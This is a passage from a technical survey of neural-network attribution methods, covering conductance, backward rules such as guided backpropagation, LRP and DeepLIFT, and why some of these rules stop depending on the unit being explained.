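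Averaging also has a drawback, which Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate with a function of two inputs. Along the diagonal, its weights are (1, 3) until both inputs reach 1, and (3, 1) beyond that. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking of the inputs reverses, although the function has the same weights at both points. They prove that no map with one score per input can always avoid this problem and still account for the full output, because an affine function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, while the map has only D scores.

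### Conductance towards a hidden unit

Dhamdhere and colleagues explain class scores, but nothing in the formula requires F to be one. To explain a hidden unit u by the units of an earlier layer, one replaces F with u:

1. Choose a baseline image, and create a series of images between it and the real one.
2. Run each image through the network, recording u and the activations of the earlier layer.
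3. At each step, take the gradient of u with respect to the earlier layer and multiply it by the change in each activation since the previous step.
4. Add up the products for each earlier unit. The grand total should be close to the change in u from the baseline to the image, and a large gap means that the steps are too coarse.

The last check works only if every path from the image to u passes through the earlier layer. It would fail if the 5×5 branch of mixed3a were used alone as the earlier layer, since a mixed3b unit also takes input from the other branches.

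It is better to use u's value before its rectifier. The gradient of the value after the rectifier is zero whenever u is off, so earlier units would get no credit for bringing u up to its threshold.

Choosing a baseline also takes more thought for a hidden unit than for a class score. Dhamdhere and colleagues rely on the score being near zero for an uninformative image, but a hidden unit may respond to that image. For instance, a black baseline could be a poor choice for unit 208 of mixed3b, which responds to the absence of colour. Conductance would then account only for the difference in the unit's response to two images that both excite it.

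### Does averaging help in practice?

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on layers mixed3a to mixed5b of InceptionV1, using 100 ImageNet images. For the channels with the highest scores, they compared each channel's score with the drop in the class score after silencing that channel. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.07 for activation alone, and 0.92 for activation times gradient.

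They regard this last result as an artifact, because silencing one channel at a time is close to measuring a gradient. But researchers often want to predict the effect of silencing a channel, and for that purpose the higher correlation is an advantage. The comparison is also mismatched, because conductance measures a channel against its activation on the baseline image, while silencing sets the channel to zero.

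Conductance did better in other tests. Silencing the channels in order of conductance changed the predicted class after an average of 3.7 channels out of 5,484, and only three images needed more than ten. The researchers also used each method to pick a few channels for telling five classes apart, then trained a simple classifier on those channels. With five channels, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With 20 channels, the averages were 88% and 84%.

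Shrikumar and colleagues removed the mismatch by setting units to their baseline activations. In a network for handwritten digits, they reset the 10% of units in a layer that had moved furthest from the baseline, and compared the change in output with the sum of the units' scores. Multiplying a single gradient by the change in activation gave errors within 0.2% of those of conductance in both convolutional layers. It took 14 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance with ten steps. DeepLift, the baseline method mentioned earlier, had an error 8% lower than conductance in the first layer and 43% lower in the second. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalizing from the single gradient's good result, because that method fails when units saturate.

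Conductance and activation times gradient may agree because the baseline is an input of all zeros. In a network without biases, scaling the image towards zero scales every unit by the same factor. No rectifier turns on or off and no pooling window selects a different unit, so the two methods give identical results. Averaging along this path can therefore capture only the changes in rectifiers and pooling that biases cause. A different baseline, such as a blurred copy of the image, would cause other changes and might well lead to a larger difference.

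### Contributions across 50,000 images

Contributions from a single image cover only the cases that occur in it. Melander and colleagues collected contributions from all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and looked for recurring patterns, a method they call contribution decomposition (CODEC). Voss and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar method that factors gradients from many examples, but CODEC factors contributions instead of gradients and explains outputs instead of hidden units.

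For each image, they computed the contribution of every hidden unit in selected layers of ResNet-50 to the highest class score, using the image path with ten steps. They then summed each channel's contributions over all positions. Keeping only positive contributions, they used a sparse autoencoder to approximate these channel totals as a combination of a few "modes", which are groups of channels with nonnegative weights. There were three times as many modes as channels. The modes explained 85% of the variance on average across layers.

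In every layer, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were, and this concentration increased with depth. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have equally large negative ones at others, but this correlation weakened with depth. This suggests that channel totals, in which positive and negative contributions cancel, lose the most information in early layers, where most of the hand-studied connections in InceptionV1 are.

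Melander and colleagues tested whether the modes matter by finding the mode most closely correlated with each of the 1,000 classes and selecting the channels with the largest weights in it. Removing these channels should reduce accuracy on that class, and keeping only these channels should preserve it. For the class "black widow", they used the two most closely correlated modes. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognize black widows and no other class. Across classes, contribution modes needed fewer channels to produce these effects than modes found in the same way from activations. Removing channels became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network.

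They repeated the experiment on ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and passes information between them. The effects were weaker, but contributions again worked better than activations. In the deeper half of the network, removing the channels of an activation mode even hurt unrelated classes more than the target, so some channels that respond strongly to a class apparently work against it.

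These interventions are good evidence that contributions identify influential channels better than activations do. They provide less support for integrated gradients, because the comparison was with activations, not with modes built from activation times gradient. Melander and colleagues show that the two methods give equal contributions if the network after the hidden layer is linear along the path. Computing integrated gradients for all 50,000 images took 4.1 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for a variant of activation times gradient.

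The third set of networks were three-layer models of the retina, with eight channels in each of the first two layers. The target was how unexpected the combined response of the output cells was. A single active mode could give several cells similar receptive fields. When several modes drove one cell, its receptive field changed with the combination, which one set of expanded weights could not have shown. The field ranged from a centre with an opposing surround to oriented or textured patterns.

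The same design should work for a hidden target such as unit 345, the boundary detector in mixed3b. But summing each channel over positions could merge the unit's two opposite cases again, so the decomposition would have to keep the positions separate.

### Frozen operations in language models

Recent work on language models also fixes non-linear parts at their values for a single input, but there this usually changes the gradient. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) freezes the normalization divisors and the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from one word to another. It also replaces other non-linear layers with trained approximations made of sparse features. Each edge in its attribution graphs is an activation times a weight, and the edges into a feature add up to its value before its activation function, much like the sum for u. *RelP*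 (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original layers and freezes a factor inside each activation function. For a rectifier, this factor already equals the slope, 0 or 1, so freezing it changes nothing. A smooth function such as x·σ(x), where σ rises gradually from 0 to 1, has an output of about 0.73 and a slope of about 0.93 at x = 1. Freezing σ lowers the slope to 0.73, so that slope times input equals the output. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects of replacing activations, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies RelP to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and finds that about 200 of them almost fully account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. This took one backward pass, while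 integrated gradients took ten and did worse. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same frozen model to group neurons and describe the groups automatically. When attention is frozen, the graphs show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it, a limitation that convolutional networks don't have.

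## Backward rules that change the rectifier

Local effective weights come from an ordinary gradient. Several older methods also run the image through the unmodified network, but use a different backward rule for the rectifier or for the weighted sum before it. Most were designed to produce pictures or heatmaps over pixels. The rules work equally well between two hidden layers, because the backward pass doesn't have to start at a class score or end at the image.

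### Four rules on the same four units

Suppose four units in one layer have weighted sums of 3, −1, 2 and −2 on some image, so only the first and third are on. A backward pass from a later unit arrives at their outputs with gradients of 1, 2, −1 and −2. Four rules then send different values further back:

| Rule | Passes the gradient back when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | the unit is on | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
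| Identity | always | 1, 2, −1, −2 |
| Deconvolution | the gradient is positive | 1, 2, 0, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | the unit is on and the gradient is positive | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The ordinary gradient measures how the later unit would respond, on this image, to a small change in the earlier unit. The identity rule gives expanded weights, which describe the influence the units would have if they had all fired. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation aim to show what excites a unit, so they discard negative gradients.

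In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to reconstruct the input pattern behind a hidden unit's activation. At each layer, their method returns values to the positions of the maxima in the pooling step, applies a rectifier to them, and convolves them with the layer's transposed filters. They argued that reconstructed activations should never be negative because the activations themselves never are. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) pointed out that, apart from the rectifier step, this method computes an ordinary gradient.

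Zeiler and Fergus used the method to diagnose problems and to see what channels respond to. One channel in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background of photographs that otherwise seemed to have little in common. Reconstructions also showed artifacts in the second layer of an existing classifier, caused by a stride of 4 in the first layer. Reducing the stride to 2 and the first layer's filters from 11×11 to 7×7 removed the artifacts and improved accuracy. To check the reconstructions, they slid a grey square over an image and found that a channel's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region in its reconstruction. This supports the location of the reconstructed pattern, but doesn't test the influence of the hidden units between the image and the channel.

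*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation and replaced max pooling with strided convolutions. Without max pooling, there are no positions of maxima to record, so deconvolution no longer uses the image at all. It still produced clear patterns for the first three layers but failed for higher ones, whose units respond to many different patterns. Guided backpropagation also requires each unit to have been active in the forward pass, which makes the result depend on the image again. Its pictures were sharper than those from deconvolution or ordinary gradients, including in a network trained with max pooling. The evidence for the method was the appearance of the pictures, not a test of whether they predicted the network's behaviour.

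### What the missing negative gradients hide

Discarding negative gradients also discards some excitation, because an early unit can excite a later unit by inhibiting another unit that inhibits the later one. The two-rectifier network from the previous section, u = 2·ReLU(h1 − h2 + 1) − 3·ReLU(h2 − h1), contains such a path.

At h1 = 1 and h2 = 1.5, both rectifiers are on and receive gradients of 2 and −3. The ordinary gradient gives h1 and h2 weights of 5 and −5. Guided backpropagation blocks the −3, so the weights become 2 and −2. The 3 missing from h1's weight is the part of its effect that excites u by suppressing the second rectifier.

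The −2 for h2 remains only because the calculation stops before the next rectifier, one layer further back, where guided backpropagation would discard it too. A map made this way would probably not show the inhibition by colour in unit 208 of mixed3b.

Deconvolution can also cancel a strong connection, as expanded weights do. In the boundary detector ReLU(h − l) + ReLU(l − h), both rectifiers receive a gradient of 1, and deconvolution passes both back even though only one unit is on, so the total for h is 1 − 1 = 0. Guided backpropagation agrees with the ordinary gradient here, giving 1 or −1 for h depending on which side has the finer texture.

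### From one hidden unit to an earlier layer

The same procedure works for all the rules in this section:

1. Run the image through the network and store the activations and pooling choices.
2. Put a starting value on the chosen later unit and zero on every other unit in its layer. For a gradient-like rule, the value is usually 1. Zeiler and Fergus used the unit's activation, which is also the usual choice for relevance.
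3. Apply the rule backwards through every layer in between.
4. Stop at the outputs of the earlier layer, before applying the rule to that layer's own rectifiers.
5. For a gradient-like rule, multiply each result by the earlier unit's activation to estimate its contribution. Relevance already includes the activation.

With deconvolution and guided backpropagation, explaining a group of later units takes one pass per unit. If two later units send gradients of 2 and −1 to the same middle unit, separate passes give 2 and 0, which sum to 2. A joint pass adds the gradients first and gives 1. Ordinary gradients and the relevance rules below avoid this problem because their result for a group is always the sum of their results for its members.

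A unit that is off has an activation of zero, so starting the backward pass with its activation gives every earlier unit zero relevance. Starting with 1 instead gives each earlier unit's share, but only if the rule can divide a possibly negative weighted sum among those units.

### Dividing relevance among the inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back shares of the network's output value instead of gradients. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defined it by a conservation requirement that the relevance a unit passes to its inputs should add up to the relevance it received. Many rules meet this requirement, so the paper proposed several.

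Let x_i be the activation of an earlier unit and w_ij its weight to a later unit j. Its input to j is z_ij = x_i · w_ij, and j's weighted sum is z_j = Σ z_ij + b_j. If R_j is the relevance of j, the basic rule is

R_i = Σ (z_ij / z_j) · R_j, summed over j

When positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, z_j is close to zero and the shares become huge. The epsilon rule limits them by moving the denominator away from zero:

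R_i = Σ z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

Some relevance disappears at each step, and more disappears as ε grows. The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by dividing positive and negative inputs separately:

R_i = Σ (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

Here z_ij⁺ and z_ij⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of z_ij. The denominators z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ sum these parts over all inputs, including the bias. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule, which uses only the positive parts. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) note in *When Explanations Lie* that excitation backpropagation, which describes attribution as a random walk back through the network, uses the same rule.

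Take a unit with inputs of 6 and −2, no bias and a relevance of 4:

| Rule | Relevance of the first input | Relevance of the second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| z+ | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The alpha-beta rule always gives the inhibitory inputs a total of −β times the unit's relevance, however weak they are. If the second input were −0.02 instead of −2, the unit's value would be 5.98, and with β = 1 that input would receive a relevance of −5.98. The z+ rule avoids this exaggeration but cannot show inhibition.

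Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign. One of their examples uses α = β = ½, which would give both inputs in the table a relevance of 2, so an inhibitory input can have a positive score. Comparing results requires knowing which convention the software uses.

None of these rules requires a separate step for the rectifier. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes relevance as passing through it unchanged. This differs from the identity rule for gradients because an inactive unit has zero activation and so receives no relevance to pass on.

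### Why the basic rule is activation times gradient

In networks of rectifiers and max pooling, the basic rule gives the same contributions as the ordinary gradient. The proof works backwards one layer at a time. Let g_j be the gradient of the chosen unit with respect to x_j, and suppose R_j = x_j · g_j for every unit j in some layer. This is true at the start because the chosen unit has gradient 1 and relevance equal to its activation.

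If unit j is on, its activation x_j equals its weighted sum z_j. The basic rule then sends to input i

(x_i · w_ij / z_j) · z_j · g_j = x_i · w_ij · g_j

The weighted sum cancels, so each unit j that is on contributes x_i · w_ij · g_j to R_i. If j is off, its relevance and the ordinary gradient through it are both zero. Summing over j gives x_i times the sum of w_ij · g_j over the units that are on. By the chain rule, that sum is g_i, so R_i = x_i · g_i. The same result holds for max-pooling, because a pooling unit passes all its relevance to the winning input, which has the same activation and receives the whole gradient.

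The basic rule equals activation times gradient only if the bias stays in the denominator and receives its own share of the relevance. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 each and the bias adds 2, for a total of 4. With a gradient of 1, the basic rule assigns 1 to each input and 2 to the bias. If the bias were left out of the denominator, each input would receive 2, twice its activation times gradient. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's relevance to be divided among the inputs, which also breaks the equality.

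The cancellation also shows when small denominators cause problems. If every layer uses the basic rule, a unit's relevance shrinks along with its weighted sum, so the product stays finite. Large values can appear when a different rule in a later layer has assigned a lot of relevance to a unit whose inputs nearly cancel. Such combinations are common because each layer can have its own rule (*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, 2023).

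### Differences from a reference

DeepLIFT explains how a unit's value differs from its value on a reference input, such as a blurred image. The method comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). Its Rescale rule replaces a rectifier's slope with a ratio called a multiplier:

m = (change in output) / (change in input)

The rectifier's multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. If the input has barely changed, the ordinary slope replaces this ratio. For a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. The chain rule combines the multipliers across layers, and multiplying the result by the change in an earlier unit's activation gives that unit's contribution.

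This helps with saturated functions such as 1 − ReLU(1 − y) from the previous section. As y rises from its reference of 0 to 2, the rectifier's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 0.5. The multiplier from y to the result is (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5, and y contributes 0.5 · 2 = 1, the full change in the result.

DeepLIFT also avoids a jump in contributions at the threshold. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, activation times gradient gives x a contribution of 10.01 and the bias −10, but just below x = 10 it gives both zero. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT gives x a contribution of 0.01 at x = 10.01 and the bias nothing. Biases never receive a contribution because they are the same for the image and the reference, so they cancel in the subtraction.

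In the two-rectifier network with h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, a reference of (0, 1) gives h1 a contribution of 7, the same as integrated gradients. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes the Rescale rule as integrated gradients applied layer by layer. With a single layer of rectifiers, the two methods agree because each rectifier's input changes at a constant rate from the reference to the image, so the rectifier's average slope equals its multiplier. With several layers, the inputs of later rectifiers can change at a varying rate, and the two methods can differ.

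A second rule, RevealCancel, handles excitation and inhibition that cancel inside one unit. Suppose a rectifier has a reference input of 0 and receives +3 and −5, so its output stays at 0. The Rescale rule assigns zero to both inputs. RevealCancel adds the inputs in both orders and averages their effects. If the +3 comes first, it raises the output by 3 and the −5 then lowers it by 3, but if the −5 comes first, neither changes the output. The +3 is therefore assigned 1.5 and the −5 is assigned −1.5. Activation times gradient and the LRP rules above cannot detect inhibition that keeps an intermediate unit off.

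### Attribution as a game

Two accounts from 2026 derive several of these rules from shared principles, which makes the rules' assumptions easier to compare. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes attribution as a game in which two players move backwards through the network, one unit at a time.

In the version that gives the ordinary gradient, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop at a unit or continue. Continuing is worthwhile only if the unit is on. The next unit is then chosen at random, with a probability proportional to the size of its weight, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. After a correction for the sizes of the weights, the gradient at an earlier unit is the number of visits on the first player's turn, which measures the total strength of open positive paths, minus the number on the opponent's turn, which measures that of open negative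 paths. Two negative weights return the turn to the first player, so the first player's visits include the indirect excitation that guided backpropagation discards. The image determines where paths stop but doesn't affect how the remaining paths divide among the next units.

In the version for the alpha-beta rule, the players choose the next unit themselves. They prefer units with large inputs but also receive a reward for keeping their choices varied. With the standard reward, the best strategy is to choose each positive input with a probability equal to its share of the positive total, and likewise for negative inputs. The rule is therefore based on the assumption that relevance should depend on activity as well as weights, and that positive and negative inputs should receive separate amounts of relevance, set by α and β.

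A temperature setting changes the reward for spreading relevance across inputs. At the standard temperature of 1, positive inputs of 3 and 1 receive 75% and 25% of the relevance. At 0.5, the shares are proportional to the squares of the inputs, so they become 90% and 10%.

The paper tuned such settings on a small set of images and tested them on others. One test scored how well the attribution matched the object's outline. On VGG-16, the version tuned for localization scored 0.685, and the best of the other methods, the epsilon rule, scored 0.613. On ResNet-50 the lead was small, 0.719 to 0.711. But existing LRP rules did better on both networks in a test that changed the highest-ranked pixels and measured the effect on the output, so matching an object's outline is a poor substitute for testing what the network uses.

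### Attribution as a flow

In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) treat relevance as a quantity that flows backwards and is conserved at every hidden unit. They compare each possible flow with a reference flow from the forward pass using relative entropy, which measures how differently the two flows divide at each unit. Exactly one conserving flow has zero relative entropy, and it divides in the same proportions as the reference at every unit.

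Choosing a rule then means choosing a reference. The signed inputs z_ij give the basic rule, their positive parts give the z+ rule, and weighting the positive and negative parts separately gives the alpha-beta rule. The minimum is zero for every suitable reference, so the principle gives no reason to prefer one rule to another. Gibaru and Nyiri say that the principle does not guarantee faithfulness.

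Common implementations of the alpha-beta rule don't conserve relevance at units with no inhibitory inputs. They drop the negative term but keep α = 2, which doubles each such unit's relevance. In one small network, this raised the total relevance from 6 to 18. Using the z+ rule at these units restores conservation.

They also show that each rule is an activation times a modified gradient. For the z+ rule, the modification is to keep only positive weights and replace the rectifier's slope with

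x_j / z_j⁺

This is the fraction of the unit's excitation that remains after inhibition. For inputs of 6 and −2, it is 4/6, or about 0.67. As the inhibition grows, the fraction falls smoothly to zero, while the ordinary slope stays at 1 until the unit switches off. The z+ rule therefore has no jump when a rectifier switches, but like the other rules it can still jump when a different unit becomes the largest in a pooling window.

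Gibaru and Nyiri also derive a new rule by comparing the whole flow with the reference, instead of only its divisions. Suppose two middle units each receive 1 from the same early unit and send 4 and 1 to a later one. The z+ rule divides a relevance of 5 into 4 and 1, based only on the last layer. The new rule balances both layers and gives about 3.3 and 1.7. Multiplying the first middle unit by nine and dividing its outgoing weight by nine leaves the network's function unchanged, but the new rule then gives about 4.3 and 0.7. The z+ rule still gives 4 and 1, which makes it safer for comparing hidden units.

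### Measurements on convolutional networks

Gibaru and Nyiri compared the rules on VGG-16 by explaining the top class score for 200 photographs. To test faithfulness, they blurred each image patch by patch, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order. A larger difference between the two effects on the output means a better ranking of the patches.

| Rule | Share of the score left to biases | Negative share of pixel relevance | Faithfulness |
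|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92% | 50% | 0.053 |
| z+ | 16% | 0% | 0.431 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 32% | 20% | 0.431 |
| New flow rule | 9% | 0% | 0.329 |
| Random | – | – | −0.001 |

The basic rule gives the exact local contributions but did little better than chance. Its positive and negative values alternated from pixel to pixel and largely cancelled within a patch, so a test on patches puts it at a disadvantage. The large share attributed to biases should also be interpreted cautiously, since Grabska-Barwińska could remove all the biases from VGG-16 with little loss of accuracy.

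A second test added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. The noise typically switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million rectifiers and changed the winner in 2,785 pooling windows. The basic rule's map changed by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% for the z+ rule, as the analysis of jumps would suggest.

The basic rule no longer equals activation times gradient on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. The network's activation function is smooth, so the basic rule uses the ratio of output to input, as RelP does, rather than the slope. Gibaru and Nyiri also held the normalization divisors constant. The two methods' pixel rankings then had a correlation of only 0.12, and the basic rule was more faithful, with a score of 0.216 against 0.063. The plain z+ rule lost a median of 45% of the output at skip connections where both inputs were negative, because it had no positive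 input to pass relevance to.

In the experiment most relevant to hidden layers, Gibaru and Nyiri examined which channels of VGG-16 carry the evidence from each part of an animal. They combined the relevance of each hidden unit with the share of that relevance that ends in a given region, which they found by starting the rule at the unit with a value of 1. In 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the z+ rule traced half of the evidence from the head through a median of 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. Typically, only three of the ten leading channels for the head were also among the ten leading channels for the body.

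This shows exactly where the z+ rule sends relevance, but Gibaru and Nyiri caution that it is not a causal test of the channels. The z+ rule also ranked the pixels almost identically for the network's top two classes, so these channels may reflect the photograph's content more than the evidence for the top class.

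## When a backward rule stops depending on the unit explained

Several modified rules return nearly the same map whichever later unit the backward pass starts from. The z+ rule, for example, gives almost the same map for different classes. Such maps cannot explain what separates one unit from another. One way to detect this problem is to deliberately damage the network and see whether the attribution changes.

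### Replacing learned weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the parameter-randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an attribution that depends on learning should change when the weights are randomized.

1. Compute the attribution for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random values and compute the attribution for the same image again.
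3. Continue backwards, one layer or block at a time, until no trained weights remain. Compare each new map with the original.

An independent version of the test randomizes a single layer and leaves the others trained, which shows how much a method depends on that layer. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs, and by two measures of visual structure. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two images, and HOG compares the directions of their edges.

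On Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, ordinary gradients changed as the randomization progressed, but guided backpropagation gave the same maps throughout. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug that had kept those maps identical in the early layers. But they confirmed that randomizing the last layer of VGG-16 leaves the guided map unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that such maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

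With input times gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the unsigned maps stayed very similar to the originals, but the rank correlation of the signed maps fell to zero almost immediately. The outline comes from the input, which is multiplied by a gradient that is now random. Contributions between hidden layers have the same weakness, because the earlier unit's activation does not depend on any weights after it. Two unrelated later units can therefore have contributions of similar size in the same places, and only a comparison that keeps the signs will show the difference.

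### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues found that the z+ rule, the usual alpha-beta rule, deconvolution and several others also fail the test, and they proved why the z+ rule does.

On a given image, the rule acts on each layer as a matrix Z. Column j of Z lists the shares in which later unit j divides its relevance among the earlier units. No entry is negative and, leaving biases aside, each column adds up to 1. Crossing n layers multiplies their matrices:

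map = C · r, with C = Z1 · Z2 · … · Zn

Here Z1 belongs to the earliest layer, and r is the relevance at the start of the backward pass. Starting from a single unit selects one column of C. If C has rank one, all its columns point in the same direction c, and

C · r = c · (γ · r)

where γ is a fixed vector and γ · r is a single number. The starting unit can then change only the map's overall scale or sign.

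The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size. Their product tends to a rank-one matrix if the sequence has a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if the corresponding later units pass relevance to no earlier unit in common. The theorem excludes this case because the product may then never approach rank one. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix has columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and multiplying it by itself leaves them unchanged.

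For a case that does converge, let every layer have the matrix with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6):

| Layers crossed | Map for later unit 1 | Map for later unit 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.720, 0.280 | 0.560, 0.440 | 0.957 |
| 3 | 0.688, 0.312 | 0.624, 0.376 | 0.993 |
| 4 | 0.675, 0.325 | 0.650, 0.350 | 0.999 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each layer multiplies the gap between the two maps by 0.4, and both maps approach (2/3, 1/3).

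The columns of the first matrix can be pictured as arrows along the edges of a cone. Each column of the next product mixes these arrows in non-negative amounts, so it lies inside the cone, and the new columns form a narrower cone. The proof uses the largest angle between any two columns. Mixing cannot widen this angle, so its cosine never decreases. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, it must converge. If it converged to a value below 1, the conditions on the limit would force it to keep growing by at least a fixed factor, which is a contradiction, so the limit is 1.

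If the matrices have negative entries, the cone need not shrink. For example, the matrix with columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1) turns every vector by 45°, so the columns of its powers stay at right angles. This is why the ordinary gradient can avoid the problem. But a few negative entries are not always enough. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices whose negative entries were weaker than the positive ones, and many of the chains still converged.

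A real network has a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. In simulations that used matrices the size of VGG-16's layers and ignored spatial position, chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially. After seven matrices, the columns of the product were parallel up to rounding error.

Deep Taylor Decomposition gives the z+ rule a theoretical justification, but a weak one. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) found that the theory reduces to input times gradient if its reference points are locally constant, and that it can justify any explanation if they vary with the input.

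### Why guided backpropagation fails differently

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation because it uses weights of both signs. Its extra rectifier also makes the backward pass non-linear, so no single matrix describes it. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that guided backpropagation tends to reconstruct the image.

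When many random filters are applied to one image patch, a filter is active only if its product with the patch is positive, so every active filter points at least slightly in the patch's direction. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients, so it adds the active filters in positive amounts only. The rest of each filter's content varies at random and cancels in the sum, leaving something close to the patch. The ordinary gradient adds some filters in positive amounts and others in negative amounts, so the patch cancels too and only noise remains. The later unit being explained affects only the amounts, and with enough filters almost any set of positive amounts gives a similar sum.

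Small filters make it easier to recover the input. Nie and colleagues estimate that filters covering 3×3 pixels in three colours need at most about a thousand channels to recover a patch with an error below 0.1. A random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise. Deconvolution in a random convolutional network also produced only noise until the researchers added max pooling. Deconvolution otherwise ignores whether units are on, but pooling restores this condition because it mostly selects units that are.

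In a trained network the reconstruction is partial, because trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained weights up to the start of its fifth convolutional block and randomized the rest. The guided backpropagation map was almost the same as the fully trained network's.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer one explanation for both kinds of rule in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that discarding negative terms turns the backward signal towards the activations at each layer, and finally towards the image. Random weights do not disturb this process, but deleting weights can. When Zheng et al. kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer, or only the first row and column of each kernel, the maps lost much of their content.

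Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence against rank-one convergence, which they take to predict no change at all. The theorem probably doesn't imply that. Convergence in convolutional layers is partly local, so deleting connections could remove relevance from whole regions without changing the pattern inside the remaining regions.

### Experiments with 200 images

Sixt and colleagues tested the rules on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers. A dense layer connects each of its units to every unit in the previous layer. They used 200 validation images and three measurements.

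First, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging rules and 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. For one photograph, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

Randomizing the weights from the last layer backwards separated the methods into the same two groups. The converging rules gave nearly unchanged maps even after randomization reached the convolutional layers. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the z+ map, as a rank-one matrix would allow. The researchers therefore also made the comparison with each map inverted and kept the higher similarity.

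The last measurement, cosine similarity convergence (CSC), keeps the trained network unchanged and randomizes the relevance. It starts with two different random relevance vectors at a chosen layer, passes both back by the same rule, and records their cosine similarity at each earlier layer. In convolutional layers, it compares the channels at each position separately. A value near 1 means the rule has erased the difference between the two starting vectors. With five random vectors per image, this gave 1,000 paths.

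Nearly all the modified rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge, and its median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. The alpha-beta rule converged with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16, but the maps were noisier. The basic LRP rule, which equals activation times gradient in these networks, did not converge.

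DeepLIFT did not converge either. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them mix, so a negative contribution that passes through a negative weight becomes positive. To test whether the mixing mattered, Sixt and colleagues removed it. The ablated version has two separate chains of matrices, and both should converge because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. They converged about as fast as the z+ rule, although rounding problems made the measurement unreliable in the first layers of ResNet-50. This ablation is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism because it changes only one part of a method that otherwise works.

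Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) made a similar comparison for three rules on VGG-16 in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*. They correlated the maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes, then removed each rule's preference for positive values. RectGrad, one of the three, passes back only the largest positive contributions.

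| Rule | Correlation, positive values only | Correlation, both signs |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 0.44 (ordinary gradient) |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| LRP | 0.99 (z+ rule) | 0.59 (basic rule) |

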